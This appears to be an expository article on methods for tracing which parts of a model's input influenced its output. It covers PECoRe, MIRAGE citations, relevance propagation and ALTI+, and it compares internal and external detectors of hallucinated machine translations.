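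Sometimes a model's account of where its answer came from is more informative than any citation. When Abbas and colleagues altered the numbers in their passages, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often gave both the altered number and the one from its memory, and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong. It did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, while the other five models did so in six cases combined. The researchers' program at first discarded these replies as undecided because they contained both numbers, but readers can see from them which number came from the passage and which from memory.

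A model's account is therefore better evidence of what it processed than of what it ignored. If a hint or a conflicting date appears in the reasoning, the model has evidently processed it, but a hint that doesn't appear may still have determined the answer.

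## Which words of the input led to which words of the output?

Someone who can run a model and read its internal numbers can estimate the input's influence without relying on the model's own citations or reasoning. Sarti and colleagues' method for this, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), pairs words in the output with the words in the context that influenced them.

In PECoRe, "context" means only the part of the input whose influence is being measured, such as the earlier sentences of a document that a model is translating. The current sentence and the translation so far are also input, but PECoRe never removes them.

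### Marking the words that depend on the context

Suppose the earlier sentences are about some women, and a model has to translate "Are they at the hotel?" into French, which has a masculine "they" (*ils*) and a feminine one (*elles*). In an illustration by Sarti and colleagues, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with the context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. The word order differs as well, so it would be hard to compare the two sentences word by word. PECoRe instead compares probabilities for a single sentence:

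1. The model translates the sentence with the context.
2. The model processes the same translation again without the context. It doesn't choose any words this time, but PECoRe records the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens at each position.
3. PECoRe compares the two sets of probabilities.
4. It marks the tokens where the change stands out from the rest of the sentence.

There are several ways to measure the change. The table shows three that use only the probability of the token in the translation. This probability is p with the context and q without it. The numbers are invented.

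| Measure | Formula | p = 0.60, q = 0.15 | p = 0.010, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | p − q | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| Likelihood ratio | p / (p + q) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| P-CXMI | log(p / q) | 1.39 | 2.30 |

The difference is large only if the context changes the probability a lot, so it is small for the second token. The other two measures depend only on how many times more likely the context makes the token, so they score the second token higher. These two always rank tokens in the same order. If the context makes no difference, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and P-CXMI is 0.

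P-CXMI stands for pointwise cross-mutual information. Fernandes and colleagues introduced it in *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021). They used it on translations of TED talks into 14 languages to find the kinds of words that depend on earlier sentences, such as pronouns and polite forms of address. Their formula is −log(q / p), which equals log(p / q) and is positive when the context makes a word more likely. Sarti and colleagues print it as −log(p / q), which would give −1.39 for the first token in the table. With that version, the highest scores would go to the words that the context made less likely. This is probably a misprint, because P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio both did well in their tests, which couldn't have happened if the two had ranked the words in opposite orders.

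The fourth measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes every token in the vocabulary into account:

KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v with context) × log[P(v with context) / P(v without context)].

Suppose the context raises "elles" from 0.15 to 0.60, lowers "ils" from 0.75 to 0.30, and leaves everything else unchanged. The KL divergence is then 0.60 × log(4) + 0.30 × log(0.4), or about 0.56. It can also be large when the context changes which alternatives are likely but leaves the chosen word's own probability the same.

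In most of their tests, Sarti and colleagues marked a token if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for its sentence. This threshold is relative to the sentence, so PECoRe can mark a weak effect in a sentence that hardly depends on the context and miss a strong effect in a sentence where most words depend on it.

### Tracing a marked word back to the context

PECoRe uses gradients to estimate which words in the context "elles" depends on. The technique comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022).

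In Yin and Neubig's main example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore ask why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of another, the foil. The explanation points to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

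One version of their score is

score of an input word = ‖ gradient of (output for the target − output for the foil) with respect to that word ‖.

The bars denote the gradient's size, a single positive number computed from its many entries. A high score therefore shows that small changes to the word would strongly affect the choice between target and foil, but not which of the two the word makes more likely.

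PECoRe chooses the foil automatically, using the token that the model would have picked at the same point without the context. After "Sont-", that token is "ils", so PECoRe scores each word of the context by how much it led the model to write "elles" instead of "ils", and keeps the words whose scores stand out. It can also use the gradient of the KL divergence to estimate how much each word contributed to the whole change in probabilities.

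Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is grammatical, so a good method should give it a high score. Contrastive scores generally picked out such words better than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the word being predicted.

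Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had found more likely. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. The improvement is real but small. The study left out gradient size, the version that PECoRe uses, because it doesn't show whether a word made the output more or less likely, and because it had matched the deciding words less well than the other methods on two of their three measures.

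A gradient only approximates the effect of removing a word. Deleting the word and running the model again measures that effect more directly, but it takes one run for every word, so researchers use gradients for long texts.

### Tests on French pronouns and ambiguous words

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on translation from English to French, using sentences in which the correct word depends on an earlier sentence. One set, SCAT+, has 250 examples from subtitles, all with pronouns such as "it" and "they". The other, DiscEval-MT, has 400 handwritten examples with either pronouns or words that have two meanings. The "bow" in "Hand me that bow" translates as *arc* if the previous sentence is about shooting, but as *ruban* if it is about wrapping a present. In both sets, software had picked out the ambiguous words, and people had marked the earlier words that resolve them.

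The researchers used three translation models: a small and a large version of OpusMT, and the multilingual mBART-50. They trained each one further on 242,000 examples with up to four earlier sentences as context, and then on 11,000 examples of ambiguous pronouns. The context included the earlier English sentences and, in the main versions of the models, their French translations.

Before looking inside the models, Sarti and colleagues checked how often the models chose the right word, and how often they did so only when given the context. The table gives the results for the large OpusMT model, which did best on all three tests among the versions trained with both languages as context.

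| Test | Right before the extra training | Right after it, with context | Right only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ pronouns | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT ambiguous words | 31% | 38% | 10% |

On SCAT+, the model was right in 83% of cases but needed the context for only 58%. In the other 25%, it chose the right word without the context too. Sarti and colleagues attribute this to the model's defaults, which are masculine pronouns and the most common meaning of an ambiguous word. If "it" refers to a boat (*bateau*, which is masculine), a model that defaults to the masculine *il* will be right even if it hasn't read about the boat. Accuracy therefore overstates how often the model used the context successfully.

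The model may still have used the context in some of those cases. The mention of the boat might have raised the probability of *il* from 0.70 to 0.95, for example. The count misses such effects because it records only which word the model chose. PECoRe's measures can detect them.

The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the labels on the cases where the model needed the context, but less well on the full test sets, as one would expect if many words there didn't depend on it. KL divergence did as well or better. The context's share of the total gradient did poorly. A model can draw heavily on the context when predicting a word and still predict the same word without it.

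Some of PECoRe's apparent mistakes were correct markings. The labels in SCAT+ cover only pronouns whose gender depends on the context, but in French the choice between formal and informal words for "you" and "your" can also depend on it. In one example, the earlier French sentences are formal, so "your chest" becomes *votre poitrine*. PECoRe correctly marked *votre* as dependent on the context, but this counted as an error because the labels didn't include it. The agreement scores therefore probably understate how well the marking works.

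To test the tracing separately, Sarti and colleagues first gave PECoRe the ambiguous words labelled in the test sets and then the words it had marked itself. Gradients of the probability difference and of the KL divergence were the most reliable across the tests, though results varied a lot between examples. Results for the best single attention head worsened the most when PECoRe used its own marks. The researchers had also picked that head by checking every head against the annotations, which a user with unannotated text can't do.

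All of these scores measure plausibility, not whether the traced words reflect the model's computation.

### When the influence is real but the word is wrong

Sarti and colleagues then ran PECoRe on translations of Wikipedia text that nobody had annotated, and found several errors caused by the context.

In one example, a mob of market women forces "the terrified King and Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris, and the next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". Without the context, the large OpusMT model correctly translates "they" as *ils*, the masculine pronoun, which French uses for mixed groups. With the context, it writes *elles*, which would mean that everyone in the carriage was female. PECoRe traces *elles* to the mob of market women, so the model seems to have connected "they" to the wrong people.

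In another example, the first sentence of a sports report gives the games' start time as 10:00 am, and the next mentions South Africa's "comfortable 26-00 win against Zambia". Without the first sentence as context, mBART-50 translates the score as "26", which drops the zeros but is understandable. With the context, it writes "26:00", as if the score were a time of day. PECoRe traces this error, which few people would have thought to test for, to "10:00" in both the English context and its French translation.

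A model can also repeat its own earlier mistakes. In a passage about reindeer herding, mBART-50 translated "reindeer" in the first sentence as *renards*, which means foxes. It correctly used *rennes* when it translated the next sentence on its own, but with the context it wrote *renards* again. Using the same word for the same thing is usually good practice in translation, but here it repeated the error.

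The context clearly influenced the output in each case, so a score for influence alone would look the same as for a good translation. The pairs are more useful than a score because they suggest what went wrong. A French speaker who sees *elles* linked to "market women" can quickly tell that the pronoun refers to the wrong people. PECoRe can't make that judgement, so someone still has to read the pairs.

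PECoRe also works with chat models. The researchers gave Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, a passage about an invented building in Groningen and asked how old the building was. Zephyr's answer included the construction date, 1877, and PECoRe traced that date to the passage. Without the passage, Zephyr made up an answer using the date of a real tower in the city.

### From pairs of words to citations

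Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to answers based on retrieved documents. Their version, MIRAGE, treats the documents as the context and turns the pairs into citations:

1. For each token in an answer, it calculates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the documents, and marks the tokens above a threshold.
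2. For each marked token, it scores every token in the documents with a contrastive gradient.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, either the top three or the top 5%.
4. It cites the documents that contain those tokens. A sentence receives all the citations of its marked tokens.

The threshold can come from the answer itself (the average score plus one standard deviation) or from examples that people have labelled. Qi and colleagues call the second method calibrated.

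MIRAGE also calculates the contrast differently from the formula in the PECoRe paper, which subtracts a probability computed without the context. The context can't affect that probability, so its gradient is zero and subtracting it doesn't change the scores. MIRAGE computes both tokens' probabilities with the documents present, so the foil does affect the scores.

One of Zephyr's answers shows how MIRAGE's citations can mislead. The question was why airlines sell more seats than a plane has, and Zephyr's answer included the claim, "According to a report from Science ABC", that airlines expect only 185 people to turn up for 200 seats. MIRAGE links the figures to document 1, which contains them. But it also links "Science ABC" to document 4, since both documents have that name in their titles. The sentence therefore gets two citations, although document 4 is about what to ask for if an airline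 offers you another flight. Document 4 may well have made the name "Science ABC" more likely to appear in the answer, but it doesn't support the claim about passenger numbers.

### Agreement with human labels

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Each question comes with retrieved documents and a one-sentence answer generated by a small multilingual model. Annotators had labelled whether each document supported the answer. As a baseline, the researchers used TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters trained mainly on English. They tested it once on the original texts and once on machine translations into English.

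The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method agreed with the annotators. The MIRAGE results use the top 5% of document tokens.

| Method | Bengali | Telugu | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 84.4 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 81.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| TRUE, with translation | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| TRUE, without translation | 33.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |

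MIRAGE's clearest advantage here is that it needs no separate checker that understands the language. Calibrated MIRAGE did slightly better than TRUE on translated text, and uncalibrated MIRAGE did slightly worse. MIRAGE's results also depend on its settings. Keeping the top three tokens instead of the top 5% lowered its averages to 84.8% and 79.0%, leaving the calibrated version only 0.6 points ahead of TRUE.

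TRUE also wasn't the strongest available checker. Qi and colleagues report a second test on the whole dataset, in which they applied MIRAGE to one document at a time. Calibrated MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for PaLM 2, a much larger language model that other researchers had trained on 250 labelled examples. The main test covered only 1,144 of the 4,720 examples, because MIRAGE requires the model's internal state from when it writes the answer, and they couldn't get the model to reproduce the annotated answer in the rest.

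A more basic problem is that the labels record whether a document supports the answer, not whether it influenced the answer. If a model answers from memory and a document happens to agree, an annotator would say that the document supports the answer, but a perfect measure of influence would give the document no credit. A better measure would therefore disagree with the annotators more often in such cases. High agreement shows that MIRAGE's citations are often useful to someone who wants supporting documents, but not that MIRAGE measures influence better than TRUE does. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't trying to establish which method best reflects what the model used.

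### Citations in longer answers

They then tested longer answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Zephyr and Llama 2 7B Chat each received five web documents per question and an instruction to cite them. The researchers removed the models' citations from the answers and had MIRAGE add its own, so that both sets of citations applied to the same text.

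No human labels were available, so the citations were scored with TRUE. Recall measures how often the documents cited for a sentence together support it. Precision measures how much each citation is needed for that support, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
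| Llama 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the improvement is in recall, and much of it probably comes from the models' failure to follow citation instructions. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%, so MIRAGE was compared with a weak baseline. For Llama 2, precision fell by almost 12 points. Newer models follow citation instructions much better, so the gap in recall may well have closed.

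The instruction to cite also seems to have changed the answers. When Qi and colleagues left it out, MIRAGE's F1 fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for Llama 2. They suggest that the models wrote sentences that were based less on the documents. The answers scored higher for correctness and fluency, though, so there may be a trade-off between how good an answer is and how easily it can be traced to the documents.

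Qi and colleagues call entailment models brittle and say that using one as the judge may undermine some of these results. In their example of TRUE accepting a false match, someone asks how a library bar code can set off an alarm if you haven't checked a book out. One of the retrieved documents is about home security systems, and explains that if you set off the siren by accident, you can stop it by entering your code on the keypad. Zephyr cites this document for its claim that "false alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad", but the document doesn't say how to prevent an alarm. TRUE still accepts the citation, probably because the two texts share so many words, whereas MIRAGE cites nothing.

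When the researchers had Zephyr generate another answer, it wrote that a person can cancel the alarm by entering a password at the keypad, and this time MIRAGE cited the document. The researchers take both results as evidence that MIRAGE reflects how the model actually used the documents.

This example is good evidence against TRUE but weaker evidence for MIRAGE. Zephyr is unlikely to have come up with a keypad from a question about library books, so the security document probably influenced the sentence about preventing alarms, and Zephyr misread it. If so, a measure of influence should cite the document, as PECoRe linked *elles* to the market women. MIRAGE may have missed the connection because its threshold depends on the other scores in the answer. Earlier sentences in the answer could also have hidden it, because they stay in place when MIRAGE removes the documents. If they already mention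 a security code, the documents may add little to the probability of the words that follow. A reader would want an empty citation here, but it doesn't show that the document had no effect.

The language models in these tests have at most 7 billion parameters and are old by current standards. Qi and colleagues expect MIRAGE to handle new languages and weaker text better than methods that need a separate checker, but they didn't test it on larger models or outside question answering.

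### Cost

The cost of MIRAGE is

2 × (cost of a forward pass) + (number of marked tokens) × (cost of a backward pass).

MIRAGE runs the text through the model twice, once with the documents and once without, to get probabilities. Each run is a forward pass. It then calculates gradients for each answer token it marks, using a backward pass that typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If it marks 40 tokens in a 300-token answer, the two forward passes and 40 backward passes take as much computation as roughly 82 forward passes. ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences, needs at least 32 forward passes, according to Qi and colleagues. MIRAGE takes less computation for short answers with only a few marked tokens, and it traces individual words instead of whole sentences.

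Gradients also require the model's parameters, so people who use a commercial model through its developer's service can't run MIRAGE on it. The method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) needs only the probabilities of the response tokens, which some services provide. Like ContextCite, it removes parts of the context and checks how likely the original response still is. But it uses earlier results to concentrate its tests on the parts that look most influential. Pan and colleagues report up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods, with equal or better results.

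Other researchers have returned to attention weights, which a model calculates anyway. *RIFT* (2026) looks for the strongest single route through these weights from an input token to the answer, instead of adding up all routes. It needs no backward pass and takes 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread. On 576 prompts from four models, its scores matched the measured effects of replacing tokens better than two older attention methods and a simple measure of distance did, but the comparison didn't include contrastive gradients. As Sarti and colleagues point out, attention weights also don't depend on which word the model chooses, so they can't separate the reasons for "barking" instead of "crying" from the reasons for "barking" instead of "walking".

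### Newer ways to trace influence

Some newer methods try to trace how a document influences later parts of an answer through earlier parts. Like ContextCite, MIRAGE can miss this influence, because it keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it removes the documents. For example, it can miss a document's influence on an age that the model calculates from a year of birth given earlier in the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each token. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of how the prompt and the earlier output affect each new token, then follows the paths back to the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also traces answers to the reasoning that a model writes before answering. These methods matter more as models write longer reasoning, since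 a document may affect the final answer mostly through that reasoning.

Another group of methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over all combinations of the other documents. Documents that state the same fact therefore share the credit. The number of combinations doubles with each added document, from 32 for five documents to 1,024 for ten, so larger sets need approximations.

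Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use such an approximation to score each document's effect on each token of an answer. They found that models tend to use a document either heavily or hardly at all, and that the document they use most is often not the one the search ranked first. In some of their tests, such mismatches affected over 70% of questions. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to single words of the context.

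What a model already knows can affect the results of these methods. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by comparing models before and after training on a set of documents. They gave both versions the same context and checked whether each of four methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley, ranked the parts of that context in the same order for both. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the context was the same, the difference came from what the model had learned.

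Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should get a high score even if the model had already learned the fact. In their example, a page of software documentation correctly says that a command works in a certain version, but gets a low score because the model had already learned this. A system that discards low-scoring passages would remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. But if the score is meant to measure influence, a low score is correct, since the model would have given the same answer without the page. PECoRe and MIRAGE weren't part of this test, but should behave similarly, since they also compare predictions with and without the context.

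## How much of a translation comes from its source, and does measuring this catch errors?

It is hard to measure how much a document influenced a model's answer if the model had already learned the answer. Translation mostly avoids this problem, because a model has to process a sentence to translate it. Each word of a translation depends on the source text, which determines what the translation should say, and on the words already translated (the prefix), which limit how the sentence can continue.

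A model can also write a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that receives a sentence about a marvellous view from a window and writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful". Researchers call such a translation detached. If the model made little use of the source, measuring how much each word depends on the source should expose the error.

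### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, estimated this dependence with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It gives the model's most likely next token a relevance of 1 and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides the relevance of each number among the numbers in the layer below that contributed to it:

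relevance passed from j to i = (relevance of j) × (positive contribution of i to j) / (sum of all positive contributions to j).

The total relevance stays the same throughout, which Voita and colleagues call the conservation principle. Once the relevance has reached the input tokens, adding it up gives

source share + prefix share = 1.

Suppose a prediction depends on three numbers, A, B and C, which contribute 3, 1 and −2. The positive contributions add up to 4, so A gets 0.75 of the relevance, B gets 0.25 and C gets nothing. The source contributes 2 to A and 1 to B, while the prefix contributes 1 to A and 4 to B.

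| Number | Relevance | Passed to the source | Passed to the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The source share of this token is 0.55, but a different rule would have given a different share. This rule ignores negative contributions, so if a source word made the chosen token less likely, that effect isn't counted. Voita and colleagues also tried counting negative contributions, but the resulting patterns didn't look reasonable to them. Attention layers don't fit the rule exactly and require an approximation.

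The shares are also relative. The first token always has a source share of 1 because there is no prefix yet, even if the translation turns out to be detached from the source. The source share then tends to fall as the prefix grows.

Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. The models trained on more data generally had higher source shares, and their source relevance was concentrated on fewer words. In the model trained on 1 million pairs, the source share fell early in training, then rose, and then changed very little.

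The source share also depended heavily on the prefix. It was higher when the models continued their own translations than when they continued human translations, perhaps because the models' translations are simpler. It dropped sharply when the prefix was the beginning of an unrelated sentence, even if that prefix was only one token long. A single wrong word may therefore make the rest of a translation depend less on the source.

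Ordinary training may contribute to this problem. During training the prefix is always correct, but in use it consists of the model's own words, which may be wrong. Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations generated by the model. When given unrelated prefixes, the model trained with minimum risk training had the highest source share. This fits Wang and Sennrich's earlier finding that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations.

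### Following words through the layers

Another way to estimate the shares is to follow how information from different tokens mixes inside the model. Attention weights alone don't show how much one token adds to another's representation, because a large weight can multiply a vector of small magnitude. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of magnitude 0.1 adds only 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of magnitude 2 adds 0.6. Norm-based analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore measures the magnitude of what each token adds.

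*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) used ALTI, which also considers how close each token's addition is to the combined result. For example, if one token adds (3, 1) and another adds (1, 1), the combined result is (4, 2), and the first token's addition is closer to it.

1. ALTI calculates the size of the result by adding its entries, ignoring any minus signs. Here the size is 6.
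2. It measures how far each addition is from the result, again by adding the differences. The distances are 2 and 4.
3. It subtracts each distance from the size, which leaves 4 and 2. A negative remainder would count as zero.
4. It divides these by their total, so the tokens' contributions are 2/3 and 1/3.

ALTI then combines the contributions across layers. If a source word contributes 0.6 to a representation in one layer, and that representation contributes 0.5 to one in the next layer, the word contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 along that path. ALTI adds up all the paths to get the word's total contribution.

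The original ALTI covered only a translation model's encoder, which processes the source. Ferrando and colleagues extended it to the decoder, which generates the translation, and called the result ALTI+. ALTI+ assigns a contribution to every token of the source and the prefix.

ALTI+ linked source words to translated words with an error rate of 38.8%, measured against links marked by people, compared with 41.4% for a norm-based method and 47.7% for attention weights. Much of the attention went to the marker at the end of the source sentence, but this marker contributed almost nothing according to ALTI+. The more attention it received, the more information came from the prefix, the part of the translation already written. A model can therefore give the end marker a lot of attention while taking very little from the source.

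ALTI+ can estimate how much of the model's last representation comes from the source. It doesn't cover the final step, in which the model turns that representation into probabilities for individual words, so unlike contrastive gradients, it can't explain why the model chose one word instead of another.

Ferrando and colleagues also caused hallucinations by inserting a token for an unknown word into the prefix. The source share was much lower in these translations than in normal ones. This supports the idea that a low source share can indicate a hallucination, but a detector has to work on errors that occur naturally.

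### Source share as a detector

Dale and colleagues tested the idea on natural errors, using a dataset by Guerreiro and colleagues. A German-to-English model had translated 1.8 million sentences that it hadn't been trained on. Guerreiro and colleagues used ten existing methods to pick 3,415 translations that were likely to be faulty. Professional annotators labelled 323 of these as hallucinations, 1,044 as less severe errors, and the rest as correct.

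The hallucinations were of three types. Fully detached translations have no support in the source. Strongly detached translations have a substantial unsupported part, and oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases by mistake.

Dale and colleagues compared two internal detectors with four external ones. The internal detectors were the source share according to ALTI+, averaged over all the tokens of a translation, and the average log-probability of the tokens, which is low when the model found its own words unlikely. The external detectors were these:

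- LaBSE and LASER each turn a sentence in any of many languages into a list of numbers. The more similar the lists for the source and the translation, the more similar their meanings should be.
- XNLI is a multilingual entailment model. The researchers used it to check whether the source entails the translation and whether the translation entails the source.
- COMET-QE estimates the quality of a translation without a correct version to compare it with.

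The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one. It also gives each detector's precision when set to catch 90% of hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
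|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source share | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |

Source share had more than twice the precision of log-probability on fully detached translations and did about as well as LaBSE. It did much worse on all hallucinations together, where its precision was 12.5%, a small improvement on the roughly 9.5% from flagging every translation. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, someone using source share would have to check about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 1,100 using LaBSE.

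Averaging probably causes much of this weakness, as the researchers also suggest. Suppose the words of a normal translation have an average source share of 0.60. If a 20-word translation contains five invented words with a share of 0.20 and the other 15 words average 0.60, its overall average is still 0.50, which may be within the normal range.

The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, reused its faulty translations and found that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" occurred 104 times. They thought the data looked synthetic, but a model may instead have memorized a common sentence from its training data and kept producing it. Either way, the scores depend heavily on how well a detector handles this one sentence.

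Dale and colleagues also used the detectors to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each of 200 sentences, used a detector to pick the best one, and had three people judge the results. Of the original translations, 20% were correct. This rose to 49% with source share, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. Source share removed about as many hallucinations as COMET-QE but left more errors of other kinds. Source share is still useful for languages that have no good external checker.

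### Why another internal detector beat external ones

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, reached a more favourable conclusion about internal measurement. They used relevance propagation, but their detector relied on how relevance was spread across the source words rather than on the source's total share.

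Misspelling or capitalising words in English sentences, or adding a random token at the start, caused some of the translations into Chinese to become detached from their source. The total source share was slightly higher in these translations, by about 0.1, but the relevance was concentrated on fewer source words and stayed on the same words from one step to the next. In a normal translation, the relevance moves through the source as the model generates the corresponding words.

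To measure this, Xu and colleagues compared the distribution of source relevance at neighbouring steps. They fed the result and the relevance of the first and last source words to a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters. They trained the classifier on about 1,000 translations of normal and altered sentences and tested it on human-labelled translations of unaltered text.

| Detector | AUROC, German to English | AUROC, English to Chinese |
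|---|---|---|
| Patterns of source relevance | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Patterns of attention | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| XLM-R classifier | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |

The measure of how little the relevance moved was the most important part. Without it, the AUROC fell to 0.766 for German to English and 0.800 for English to Chinese.

These results conflict less with those of Dale and colleagues than they seem to. Dale and colleagues found that LaBSE was the best external detector for hallucinations as a whole, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it. Both studies tested LASER and COMET-QE, and the internal method had a higher AUROC than either of them in both studies.

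The studies also counted different errors. Xu and colleagues counted only translations with large segments unrelated to the source, and put those with a few unfaithful phrases in the non-hallucinated group. In the other study, source share also did very well on fully detached translations, and LaBSE's advantage came from the other types of error.

The test material was different too. The German texts were EU laws, while the XLM-R classifier had been trained on artificial errors in mostly news text, which probably explains why it did worse than guessing on the laws. The English texts were transcripts of talks with many rare words, which may have made LASER less accurate. Xu and colleagues had also chosen some of the test translations because LASER or another quality score rated them badly. This selection includes correct translations that those methods score badly, so it may make the methods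 look worse than they would on ordinary text. The dataset that Dale and colleagues used has a similar bias against COMET-QE.

The studies disagree about the total source share. It was low in natural hallucinations when measured with ALTI+, but slightly high in artificial ones when measured with relevance propagation. The difference could come from how the researchers calculated the shares or from the altered sources. A model that relies repeatedly on the same few source words may get a high source share without translating the sentence.

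Xu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 10,000 news sentences, where hallucinations are rare. Of the 20 translations that the relevance classifier considered most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations, compared with 35% for LASER. Requiring both detectors to agree left nine translations, eight of which were hallucinations. Internal and external detectors make different mistakes, so combining them can greatly reduce false alarms, but it also misses more errors.

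### Errors that draw heavily on the source

A low source share can reveal that a translation is detached from its source, but many bad translations aren't. For example, a translation of the budget memo that swaps the two days still takes both from the source, so its source share should be about normal.

Dale and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the 1,044 less severe errors, whose source shares had much the same distribution as those of correct translations. LaBSE also missed most of these errors, probably because a wrong detail hardly changes a sentence's overall similarity to its source.

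A classifier can miss even a translation that people consider detached from its source. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a German law refers to goods sent to the Community in the same condition in which they were sent for exhibition. The model's translation includes the words "IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". The relevance classifier accepted this translation, although the annotators labelled it a detached hallucination. Xu and colleagues attribute such misses to long passages with rare words that the model mistranslates while still processing the source normally.

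A threshold on the source share can't solve this, because correct and incorrect translations can have the same source share. In a later test by Dale and colleagues, a model correctly translated "Jeez." into Spanish as "Dios mío.", but it translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo.", which adds the word for "friend". Both translations had a source share of 0.58.

### More languages change the ranking

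That later test is part of HalOmi, a benchmark that covers 18 translation directions and includes languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, Kashmiri and Manipuri. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators marked the words that a multilingual model called NLLB-200 had added or omitted. The benchmark has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which also uses it.

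A translation can leave out half of the source and still have a high source share, because all the words it does contain may come from the source. To detect omissions, Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation and measured how much each source word contributed to the translation. If several source words contributed very little, the model may have skipped them.

The table gives the average over all 18 directions. The scores extend AUROC to several levels of severity, and 0.5 is still guessing.

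| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Source share | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Use of each source word | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Source share no longer beat plain log-probability, and LaBSE no longer had a clear lead. A detector based on unusual attention patterns scored only 0.53 on hallucinations, although it had done well on the German-to-English data. Results from one language pair are therefore a poor guide to others.

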